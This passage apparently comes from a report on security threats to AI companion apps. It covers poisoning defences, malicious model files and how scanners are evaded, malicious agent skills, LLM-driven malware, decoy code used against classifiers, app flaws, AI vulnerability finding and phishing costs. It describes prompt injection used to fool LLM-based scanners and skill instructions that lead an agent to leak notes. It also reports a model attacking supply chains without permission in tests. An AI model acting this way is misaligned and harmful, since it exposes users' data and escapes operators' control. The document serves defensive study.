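A correctly labelled record usually lies nearest to its own class and receives no penalty. A relabelled attack still lies close to the other attacks, so it moves down the ranking. The table gives the macro-F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 499 test cases.

| Poison added, as a share of the records | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
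| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

Apurba and colleagues say their defence recovered 100% of the tool's clean score when 1% of the data was poisoned and 57% when 30% was. But at 30%, the tool kept 62% of its clean score without the defence. Moving suspicious records down also displaced useful ones, so at the higher rates the defence did slightly more harm than good. This happened even though the defence had learned the class averages from clean records, an advantage it would lose if an attacker poisoned those records first.

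The tool was also weak before any attack. XGBoost, a conventional classifier that doesn't consult stored records, scored 0.678 on the same cases. Adding one or two poisoned records had no effect because the tool always looked at five records. The researchers did not try records designed to evade the check. They recommend using the tool alongside a conventional detector, mainly because the tool can explain its decisions.

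### Artists who alter their own work

Some people poison data to protect themselves. Glaze and Nightshade, two free tools from the University of Chicago, let artists make changes that people hardly notice to their pictures before publishing them. An image generator trained on the changed pictures learns something false about the artist's style, in the case of Glaze, or about what the pictures show, in the case of Nightshade. In the two-level formula, the artist chooses P, and she wants a model that can't imitate her or that performs worse because it was trained on her work without permission.

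The artist also has the attacker's disadvantage of moving first. A company can collect her picture years after she publishes it and clean it with methods that did not exist at the time. In 2025, another group of researchers presented LightShed, a tool that learns to recognise and remove such alterations. People who don't want a company to train on their conversations with a companion have no equally discreet protection, because any change to a sentence is noticeable.

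## Malicious code in models, add-ons and packages

Malicious code can arrive in a model's file, in a software package the developer uses, or in an add-on that gives the companion a new ability. It runs on the computer itself, where it can read stored conversations and passwords without involving the companion, whereas a poisoned model does harm through what it writes and the tools it calls. The cases and tests below involve model-sharing sites, developers' tools and general assistants, not dedicated companion apps.

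### Model files that run code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, but its file may also contain code. Python, the language developers use for most machine learning, has a format called pickle for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. The instructions can call functions from Python's libraries, so loading the file runs a small program. If an attacker wrote the file, their code runs before the model produces any text.

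*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes pickle as the most popular format for shared models. Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing them, has more than 2.5 million models and 13 million users. A company that builds a companion on a downloaded model has to trust the uploader or check the file.

Formats that hold only numbers avoid this risk. A safetensors file begins with a table listing the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading software copies them into memory and runs no code from the file. The format doesn't protect against a backdoor learned in training, which is stored in the numbers, or against malicious code in the separate program files that some models need.

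Pradhan and colleagues cite two searches of Hugging Face for malicious models. MalHug examined about 760,000 models and found 91 malicious ones, or one in 8,400. ModelTracer found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. The rates may differ because the searches covered different models or because their detectors flagged different things. Both searches counted malicious files and did not measure how many people were harmed. Some malicious files on the site are researchers' demonstrations, with names such as "dont_download_this".

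### A compromised package

Developers rarely write a whole app themselves. They download packages, ready-made pieces of software for common jobs, from public collections such as PyPI for Python. LiteLLM, for example, connects an app to language models from several companies, which the maker of a companion might well need to do.

In late March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM and several other projects, according to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The group got in through compromised packages on PyPI and malicious changes it proposed to the projects' code. It then added a program that stole credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud service and GitHub, from the computers developers use to build software. TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by working with ransomware and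 extortion gangs. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, responded to numerous break-ins connected with the campaign, but Google did not publish the number of victims.

The same group later attacked packages on two other large collections, npm and Docker Hub, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The group also sold stolen credentials for AI tools to other criminals. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes how attackers broke into companies' cloud accounts and used up their paid access to language models. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in charges in one day, and the worst cases reached $1 million. For a small company with a companion app, a bill of that size could be as serious as the theft of its users' conversations, and the same stolen keys might allow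 both.

### Add-ons for a personal agent

OpenClaw, the personal agent on which Zhang and colleagues tested their memory filter, accepts add-ons called skills. A skill might let the agent manage a calendar or order groceries. Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace.

In early February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, a Google service that scans files for malware, reported malicious packages disguised as OpenClaw skills. Hidden routines in the packages ran unauthorised code on the user's computer. Because OpenClaw has extensive access to that computer, a skill can download more malware or search the user's files and send them elsewhere. Google Threat Intelligence Group does not give the number of malicious skills or affected users in its May edition. As a result of the discovery, the marketplace now has VirusTotal scan every published skill.

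A skill may contain both code and instructions for the language model, and either can be malicious. Suppose the user from the earlier examples installs a skill that reads her hospital's appointment system. Malicious code in the skill could copy her companion's notes directly. A malicious instruction could instead get the companion to send the notes itself, using access it already has, and a check of the code alone would miss this.

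Attackers can also misuse an assistant's settings, even when its language model works as intended. In attacks on cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe, a North Korean group altered a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. From then on, starting the assistant also downloaded a program that gave the attackers access to the computer, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

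### Three jobs for a language model

A language model can write malicious code before an attack, vary existing code so that security software doesn't recognise it, or supply instructions to malware while it runs. The table shows examples from Google's reports. Several are prototypes that may never have harmed anyone.

| Malware | What the language model does | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| CANFAIL, LONGSTREAM | Writes decoy code in advance | In use against Ukrainian organisations |
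| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Prototype |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes ransomware scripts during the attack | Proof of concept |
| HONESTCUE | Writes the code that fetches further malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents | In use against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches the infected computer for secrets | In use by attackers |
| PROMPTSPY | Decides where to tap on a phone's screen | No victims reported by Google |

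The main benefit of having a model write code is speed. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems in the second quarter of 2026 and used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign against others from there. The campaign captured thousands of credentials in less than six hours. But relying on a commercial model can also expose an attacker. The November 2025 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian group that asked Gemini for help with a script containing the address of the group's control server and its encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the operation.

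Malware writers varied their code long before language models existed. Traditional antivirus software looks for signatures, patterns that match known malware. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) explains that malware can avoid them by changing its structure while keeping its function. PROMPTFLUX was an attempt to have Gemini make these changes, and one version requested a complete rewrite of its code every hour. When Google found the program in June 2025, the developer had disabled the part that would have installed the new code, and the program could not compromise a device.

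CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM use a simpler method and have reached real targets. Their developers had a language model add large amounts of working but pointless code to hide the malicious part. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving status in 32 places. In CANFAIL, the model left comments marking certain blocks of code as unused, which made the decoys easy for analysts to identify.

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw calling a language model in a live operation. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine in 2025. The malware was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompted an openly available Qwen model to write commands for gathering information about the computer and copying the user's documents. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers.

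Malware that depends on an outside model can fail if the model's provider refuses the request or closes the account. Attackers have several ways around this. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen access keys. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) points out that HONESTCUE's request to Gemini would look harmless to anyone who didn't know what the answer was for. QUIETVAULT uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer. A companion running on a user's own computer might be useful to such malware, since it already has information about where she keeps private things, but none of Google's reports describes such a case.

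PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of everything visible on the phone's screen and receives the position of the next tap or swipe. Encrypting a companion's messages between the phone and the server would not protect them from a program that reads the screen. PROMPTSPY can also record the user's PIN or unlock pattern and cover the "Uninstall" button with an invisible layer that blocks taps. Google disabled the attackers' accounts and found no app containing PROMPTSPY in its Play Store.

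Attackers' use of AI developed quickly over the year these reports cover. In February 2026, Google had not seen state-backed attackers gain capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat. In September, it had still not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets. In November, it described a server where AI agents looked for flaws in popular web applications, wrote code to exploit them and ran it without human involvement. The operator seemed most interested in French websites. Google noted that such systems currently sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

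Google sells security services and can observe misuse of Gemini better than misuse of other models. Its reports may therefore underrepresent attackers who run an open model on their own computers. The reports are better evidence that a technique exists than of how common it is.

### How a malware classifier works

Signatures fail against code that nobody has seen before, so modern security software also uses classifiers, which turn a file into a list of features and calculate a risk score from them. Some features describe the file itself, such as its size, the text it contains and the system functions it can call. Others describe what the program does when it runs, such as opening many documents or contacting an unfamiliar server. In the simplest version, the score s(x) of a program x is a weighted sum of its features, as in the linear image classifier. Practical systems often use many small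 decision trees or a neural network instead.

A tester can compare malware classifiers fairly by setting them all to the same false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and measuring how much malware each one catches. Liu used this method to compare injection detectors.

The attacker wants a program with a lower score that still does its job:

min_{x′} s(x′), subject to B(x′) = B(x),

where B stands for the behaviour she needs, such as copying documents and sending them to her.

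This constraint makes altering a program harder than altering an image. Almost any small change to a picture produces another valid picture, but changing one byte of a program may stop it from running. The attacker can use the gradient-sign attack to find which features to change, but there may be no working program with those features. If the ability to contact a server raises the score, she can't remove it from malware that has to send her documents. She also has to check that the new version still works, and no method can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave identically. Word-swapping attacks on text classifiers face a similar constraint, and Ebrahimi and colleagues found few substitutions that preserved a review's meaning.

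But software also gives the attacker a freedom that a picture doesn't, because she can add material with no effect on what the program accomplishes. Suppose that reading saved passwords adds 3 to the score, contacting an unfamiliar server adds 2, and each ordinary administrative request subtracts 0.1. (These weights are invented.) The malware's score is 5, above a threshold of 4. If it made 32 pointless requests, as LONGSTREAM does, the score would fall to

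5 − 32 × 0.1 = 1.8.

Google did not report how much LONGSTREAM's decoys actually helped it evade detection.

A developer can close this gap by allowing only weights of zero or more. Adding material then can't lower the score, as long as the features count things or record whether they are present. Adding harmless code would still lower a feature such as the proportion of suspicious code. But the classifier can no longer use evidence that a program is harmless, so it may flag more legitimate software.

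Monitoring behaviour makes decoys less useful. Erukude and colleagues describe security tools that watch a running system for unusual activity instead of matching known code. PROMPTSTEAL can receive differently worded commands each time, but it still has to gather documents and send them out. But a monitor has to let the program run for a while, and some documents may be sent out before it raises an alarm. Many legitimate programs, including backup software, also copy documents to a server.

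### Why detection rates fall over time

Erukude and colleagues reviewed more than 70 publications and list many kinds of malware detector, but they give no detection rates for them. A published rate would also apply only to the malware in the test. If u is the share of malware that differs from anything in the classifier's training data, the overall rate is

D = (1 − u) · D_known + u · D_new.

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of familiar malware and 50% of new kinds at the same false-positive rate. When 10% of malware is new, it catches 90.5% overall. If it isn't retrained and the new share grows to 60%, it catches only 68%. Language models could speed up this decline by making new variants easier to produce. The size of the effect depends on whether the classifier relies on the code's appearance, which a language model can easily change, or on behaviour that the attacker needs.

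To test a classifier realistically, the developer therefore trains it on files collected before a certain date and tests it on later ones. If the developer splits the files at random instead, variants of the same program can end up in both the training and test sets, and the result will be too optimistic. Liu's tests of injection detectors showed a similar effect with text. Regular retraining helps, but harmless software also changes over time, so the developer has to adjust the threshold as well. Retraining on files submitted by strangers also gives attackers a chance to poison the data.

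### What model scanners miss

Scanners for model files come in two main types. A static scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and compares the functions they call with a list of forbidden or permitted ones. A dynamic scanner loads the model and monitors its calls to the operating system. The dynamic method needs more computing power, and it needs an isolated computer because the malicious code may run.

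A list of forbidden functions is never complete, because Python has many ways to do the same thing. *PickleBall* (2025) showed this with specially built files. One file wrote to another file of the attacker's choice. The static scanner ModelScan missed it because the function it used was not on the list, and the dynamic scanner ModelTracer missed it because writing a file did not count as malicious. ModelScan also accepted a second file, whose harmful function appeared to belong to a permitted part of a library. ModelTracer caught that file, but only after the harmful function had run.

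An earlier attack hid malicious instructions behind a harmless first layer, the only layer that scanners examined. Developers of several scanners have since changed them to examine deeper layers. Pradhan and colleagues argue that such repairs address individual attacks but leave the general weakness in place.

In July 2026, researchers tested ten scanners and four model-sharing sites with new attacks. The most successful attack disguised malicious code as a component that scanners trust, and it evaded the scanners in 63% of cases. To the researchers' knowledge, it was also the first to get past the restricted loader in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. That loader is on by default and accepts only approved functions.

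Using several scanners helps less than one might expect. If ten scanners each missed 63% of malicious files independently, all ten would miss only

0.63¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

In practice, many scanners rely on similar lists and trust the same components. In one comparison, a single file got past every scanner, including the five that Hugging Face uses. An earlier attack, PickleCloak, got past only two of eight. Pradhan and colleagues designed their attack to defeat scanners, so the 63% figure does not apply to ordinary malicious files. Their suggested improvements raised the restricted loader's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, by 19%. A company can avoid much of this contest between attackers and scanners by accepting only files that contain nothing but numbers.

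### Scanning add-ons

An add-on has to contain code or instructions, so it can't be distributed in a number-only format as a model can. VirusTotal's scanner for ClawHub examines what a skill's code would do and looks for unauthorised network connections, malicious code and unsafe instructions to the agent. The marketplace then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it. Google, which owns VirusTotal, has not published how many malicious skills the scanner misses or how many harmless ones it blocks.

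Malicious skills are hard to detect because the same code can be harmless in one skill and suspicious in another. Code that reads a user's mail and sends part of it to a server is normal in a translation skill but alarming in a weather skill. A scanner therefore has to compare the code with the skill's description. A language model could do this, but an attacker can try to manipulate the model. For example, FRUITSHELL, malware that Google observed in use in 2025, contains an indirect prompt injection meant to get it past security systems based on language models. A skill can also download new code after a scanner has approved it, so a check at publication is not enough.

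### Signatures, isolation and permissions

A digital signature lets a user check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since. The publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the user's software verifies the signature with a matching public key. This stops an attacker who replaces a package on its way to the user, but not one who controls the system that publishes it. For example, TeamPCP extracted access tokens from developers' automated build systems and used them to publish compromised package versions that passed automated trust checks.

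A company can protect itself against a sudden malicious update by accepting only versions whose fingerprints it has already reviewed, but it then receives security fixes later. The agents on the server that Google found in November compared code from before and after a fix to find the flaw it corrected, so a delay of weeks could leave a companion open to an attack that a program developed automatically.

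Isolation limits the damage when malicious code gets through. A developer can open an unfamiliar pickle file on a computer with no network connection or stored passwords, copy out the model's numbers and save them in a safer format. Any malicious code in the file then has nothing to steal and no way to send data out. An add-on can run in a similar closed environment, with access only to the data it needs.

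Permissions apply this principle to each add-on in normal use. A weather skill needs network access but has no reason to read the user's diary, while a diary search can run offline. With only the access it needs, neither skill could easily leak the diary on its own. The protection is weaker if the companion passes information from one skill to the other, and weaker still for skills that need both kinds of access, such as one that sends the user's notes to a therapist.

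A single broad permission can also undo the separation between a companion and its add-ons. PROMPTSPY reads the screen through Android's accessibility functions, which help people with disabilities use a phone. These functions let it see and operate other apps, including a companion that blocks all add-ons from its memories.

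## Finding flaws in companion software

Ordinary programming mistakes in a companion app can expose its users' conversations to strangers, even if the app contains no malicious code. In March 2026, Oversecured, a company that sells automated security scanning for mobile apps, reported 14 critical and 311 high-severity flaws in 17 popular Android companion apps, which together had more than 150 million installations. Ten of the apps had flaws that could lead an attacker to stored conversations, according to SecurityBrief UK's *AI girlfriend apps exposed private chats in security audit* (2026), and in six apps a critical flaw could expose the chats directly.

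These results come from dedicated companion apps. The tests of language models described further on used other software.

### Keys, scripts and stolen files

A companion app that uses another company's model needs a secret token, which should be kept on the developer's server. One app with more than ten million downloads contained both the token for OpenAI's models and a private key for Google's cloud, so anyone who downloaded it could extract them with a standard tool. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) explains that a thief could use the token at the developer's expense, and that the key gave access to the developer's billing system. The key would also give access to users' conversations if the developer kept them in the same cloud project, which Oversecured did not establish. The developer has to cancel both credentials and issue new ones, because older copies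 of the app would still contain them even if the next version did not.

Another app with over ten million downloads displayed the chat as a web page that could run scripts, and it let any other app on the phone supply the page's content. A malicious app could therefore run its own script inside the chat to read the messages on the screen, steal the token that keeps the user logged in, or insert messages that seemed to come from the companion. The result would look to the user much like a successful prompt injection, but adversarial training would not help because the attack does not involve the language model.

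Android normally prevents one app from reading another's private files. Oversecured reported a flaw that removed this protection from an app with a million downloads that is known for sexual content. An attacker could copy stored chats, photos, voice messages and login tokens. Biometric Update's *Aura breach and AI companion app flaws sharpen privacy fears* describes a related problem in an app with more than 50 million installs, where a malicious advertisement could have searched its database of conversations.

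Oversecured withheld the apps' names because developers had not fixed the flaws when it published its findings. This protects users but prevents outsiders from checking the claims. Neither Biometric Update nor SecurityBrief UK reports any independent confirmation or later fixes. By contrast, Oversecured's *300+ mobile vulnerabilities we've found in the apps you've heard of* lists 185 flaws in other products that anyone can look up in a public database.

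The totals also need some caution. Kaspersky's *Brain drain*, about a similar Oversecured study of mental-health apps, explains that Oversecured's scanner compares an app's code with known patterns of weakness. A match is a reason to look more closely, but the number of matches does not show how many flaws an attacker could exploit. Oversecured also has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers.

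However, actual leaks make the general picture credible. According to Biometric Update, an unprotected server exposed 43 million messages and 600,000 photos from more than 400,000 users of Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat in October 2025. In February 2026, a misconfigured database exposed 300 million messages from 25 million users of another AI chat app.

### How a language model looks for a flaw

A pattern scanner finds mistakes that resemble known ones. A language model can also reason about what a particular program does. Suppose a user sends her companion a photo with a caption stored in the file, and the app opens it with a software library. The model reads the library's code and finds that one function copies the caption into a space of fixed size without checking whether it fits. It hypothesizes that an overlong caption would overwrite other data in memory.

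To test this, the model writes a script that produces such a photo and runs the library on it, together with a tool that stops the program when it writes outside its permitted memory. If nothing happens, the model revises its hypothesis or looks elsewhere. If the program fails as predicted, the model has confirmed the fault and can propose a repair, such as rejecting captions that are too long. It then rebuilds the library, tries the photo again and runs the library's ordinary tests to see whether everything else still works. (The example is invented, but the steps are those of real systems.)

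The photo that confirms the fault is useful to an attacker as well as to the developer. Let P(x) be what the program does with input x. An attacker needs a single x for which P(x) is unsafe, although turning a crash into control of the computer may take much more work. The developer needs a new program P′ with two properties:

P′(x) is safe for every x,
P′(x) = P(x) for every legitimate x.

The attacker can use the photo as a starting point, and the developer can use it as a first test. But the developer can test only some of the possible inputs, so a repair that passes every test may still be wrong.

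### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automated repair was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, organised the two-year competition, and seven of 42 teams reached the final. For about 143 hours, their systems searched open-source programs written in C and Java without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in most of the programs. The programs included software that a companion app might also use, for transferring data and for reading images and PDF files, but no companion app.

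Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to the corrected figures in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. A later count in *SoK*, an analysis of the competition (not the prompt-injection survey mentioned earlier), raised this to 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

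DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task, but a task could be as small as judging whether a warning was genuine. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports total spending of $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched. This figure overestimates the cost per flaw because the teams often worked on the same flaws, and the money also paid for all their other tasks. Neither figure includes the engineers' work building the systems.

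*SoK* helps explain what the language models contributed. Several of its contributors work at Georgia Tech, which also supplied part of the winning team. The paper first tests fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Under ideal conditions, fuzzing found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, often because randomly changing an input rarely produces one in the right format. For 15 of these flaws, the system had information about which part of the code had recently changed and could concentrate on it.

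Reliability decided the competition. The winning system scored nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, mostly because it kept running after its closest rivals had stopped. The researchers estimate that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably throughout.

They also measured how often a patch passes the tests but is still wrong. For each flaw, they gave two simple repair agents an input that triggered it. Both agents ran the fairly old Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's patches that had passed every automatic check, and 46% of the other's. Some patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without removing its cause. Another prevented a crash but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. In the final, about 84% of the winning team's patches were correct, compared with less than a third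 for each of two other teams.

### The models of 2026

Since the competition, general language models have become much better at finding and exploiting flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

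AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

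OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about equally well. The Decoder reports that it led AISI's later comparison with 71.4% on expert tasks, so Mythos Preview's April score of 73% is evidently not directly comparable. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By mid-May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the company attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second, previously unsolved simulation in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

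AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models significantly exceeded this trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI did not know whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster progress.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September and was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, offers some outside support, although Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems,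 compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These evaluations mainly measured attacks, so they show that a model can find and exploit a flaw, but not that it can write a correct patch. AISI found in September that, in simulations, Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A companion's developer should therefore let such a model work only on an isolated copy of the app, without real users' data.

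### Early access for defenders

A program's developer has its source code, knows how it should behave and can run thousands of tests without anyone noticing. Attackers share part of this advantage when the code is public, as it is for many of the libraries in a companion app. They can also take apart the app itself, and anyone who did so could have extracted the credentials that Oversecured found. The code on the developer's server remains private unless somebody breaks in.

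AI companies have tried to help defenders by giving them powerful models first. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, started with companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, and the Linux Foundation. By May, it had about 50 partners, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that it later expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. OpenAI has similar programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak.

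Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Mozilla has its own security staff and can send updates directly to its users, but few open-source projects or makers of companion apps have comparable resources.

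The head start is also short. AISI concludes that downloadable models, which an attacker can run on their own computer without a company's permission, trail the leading ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model released in June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's shorter cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On the long simulated attacks, it matched a model from November 2025.

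### One open flaw

Suppose developers have fixed 90% of the flaws in a companion's software, and an attacker independently finds five of the original flaws at random. The chance that the developers have fixed all five is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%,

which leaves a 41% chance that at least one is still open. To raise the first figure to 90%, they would have to fix about 98% of all flaws.

In practice, the attacker's finds are not random or independent, because people who use the same models tend to find the same flaws. If developers fix these flaws first, most of what the attacker finds will already be fixed, and the chance that all five flaws are fixed will be higher than 59%. If the reports sit in a queue, the overlap helps the attacker, who is likely to find flaws that are still waiting to be fixed.

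The calculation also assumes that one open flaw is enough. If the attacker needed two of the five, for instance one to get into the app and another to reach the stored conversations, the chance of success would be

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 · 0.1 · 0.9⁴ ≈ 8%.

Isolation and narrow permissions can provide as much protection as many patches. A developer who keeps conversations in a separate system with its own credentials forces the attacker to find a second way in to reach them.

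### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By late May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Once people had checked a flaw, Anthropic reported it to the project's maintainers, the often unpaid programmers who look after the code. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, quoted the first public figures, and Anthropic (2026) published newer ones in November. The table compares the two sets, and its last two rows are calculated from the others.

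| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Over these months, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, while the number of known patches grew by about three a day.

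The number of patches is uncertain. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic's figure may be too low. But Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public register, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). He also found 1,654 duplicates. Anthropic acknowledges in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many reported findings were duplicates and that it lowered some of its totals in November as a result.

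Repairing a flaw takes longer than finding it. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes the security firm Tuskira's study of the May data. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours. But after they publish a fix, other developers commonly need two to six weeks to include it in their own products and test that it breaks nothing. Tuskira estimates that companies install a fix three to five months after the private report. That is almost as long as downloadable models take to catch up with restricted ones, so attackers may have equally capable tools while many users are still waiting for the patch.

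Attackers can also use a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes. The agents on the server that Google found in November did this. If the photo library in the earlier example is patched, the user remains unprotected until the companion's developer builds a new version of the app and she installs it.

Maintainers were already receiving too many reports before Mythos Preview existed. In March 2026, they told Axios that AI agents were flooding them with vague and faulty reports (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). The data-transfer program curl had ended its rewards for reported flaws in January for this reason. Since the spring, a larger share of reports has been correct, but the total number has risen sharply. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much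 of the internet, went from receiving about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the Linux private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same tools kept reporting the same flaws.

Even fairly accurate reports create a lot of work. Outside security firms confirmed about 90% of a sample of Mythos Preview's serious findings. But when curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, examined 34 reports he had received from Anthropic by November, he concluded that 19 described no security flaw and confirmed six as minor flaws. By then Anthropic had begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, and it is unclear whether the curl reports were among these. The 90% figure may therefore overstate the accuracy of the reports maintainers receive.

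Few projects have people to spare for this work. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a survey of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers. According to the Atlantic Council, seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have contributed to $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers deal with the reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, which would give them time to check each patch but leave known flaws unfixed for longer.

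### What a small developer can use

The most restricted tools are mainly for large companies and important open-source projects, so the maker of a small companion app is unlikely to get them early. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) describes two alternatives that Anthropic offered in May: Claude Security, a scanning service for its enterprise customers, and a programme that gives approved security professionals access to models with fewer restrictions. A small developer might hire such a professional. Anthropic has since added a standalone scanner that maintainers can request directly, but it is meant for open-source software, so a company that keeps its app's code secret may not qualify.

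The systems from the AI Cyber Challenge are open source, so a small developer can download them, but running them is harder. The teams used large groups of cloud computers and had budgets of hundreds of dollars for each program. The final also covered only code in C and Java. *SoK* calls for cheaper versions that run on a single machine. A general model such as GLM-5.2 may be more practical, but the developer would still need someone who can judge its findings and check its patches.

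Much of what Oversecured reported can be found and fixed without an advanced model. An ordinary scanner can detect a secret key in an app before publication, and the developer can then move the key to the server. Preventing other apps from supplying content to the chat screen is also routine. Developers benefit from the large programmes too, because fixes to Android and shared libraries reach companion apps if developers and users install them.

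Small developers may face little outside pressure to do this work. According to Oversecured, by March 2026 no regulator had acted against a companion app over security flaws in the app itself, although Italy had fined Replika's developer €5 million for breaching data protection law. An earlier Mozilla review of romantic chatbots, summarised in Avast's *Unveiling the truth behind AI relationship chatbots*, found that 10 of 11 failed minimum standards that include requiring strong passwords and having a way to handle security flaws. A company without such a process may never act on a flaw that a researcher finds and tries to report.

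## Phishing and fraud written, delivered and detected by AI

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to reveal information, open a harmful link or send money. An attacker who persuades a user to hand over her password this way doesn't need a flaw in her companion's software. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person, for instance by mentioning her job or a colleague. Language models can write these messages, keep up the conversations that follow and help detect the fraud. The experiments below tested a disguised chat partner, email assistants, phishing detectors and people's responses to emails, but no dedicated companion app.

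### What a cheaper message changes

A fraudster's expected profit per target is

profit = pT − c,

where p is the chance of success, T the amount taken from a victim and c the cost of approaching one target. Suppose one target in 1,000 falls for a fraud and loses $1,000, so the expected takings are $1 per target. (The figures in this example are invented.) If a person spends $10 worth of time on each target, the fraudster loses $9 per target. If a language model does the work for $0.05, the fraudster gains $0.95, although people are no easier to deceive than before.

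The fraud breaks even when p = c/T, where p is the share of targets who pay, c is the cost of approaching each target, and T is the amount each victim loses. If T is $1,000, one target in 100 has to pay when an approach costs $10, but only one in 20,000 when it costs $0.05. Cheaper approaches also make poorer victims worth targeting. If 0.1% of targets pay, each victim has to lose at least $10,000 to cover the cost at $10 per approach, but only $50 at $0.05.

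Building the automated system also has a fixed cost F, so the total profit from N targets is N(pT − c) − F. If F is $5,000, the fraudster in the example has to approach 5,264 people to recover it, so the fixed cost favours large campaigns.

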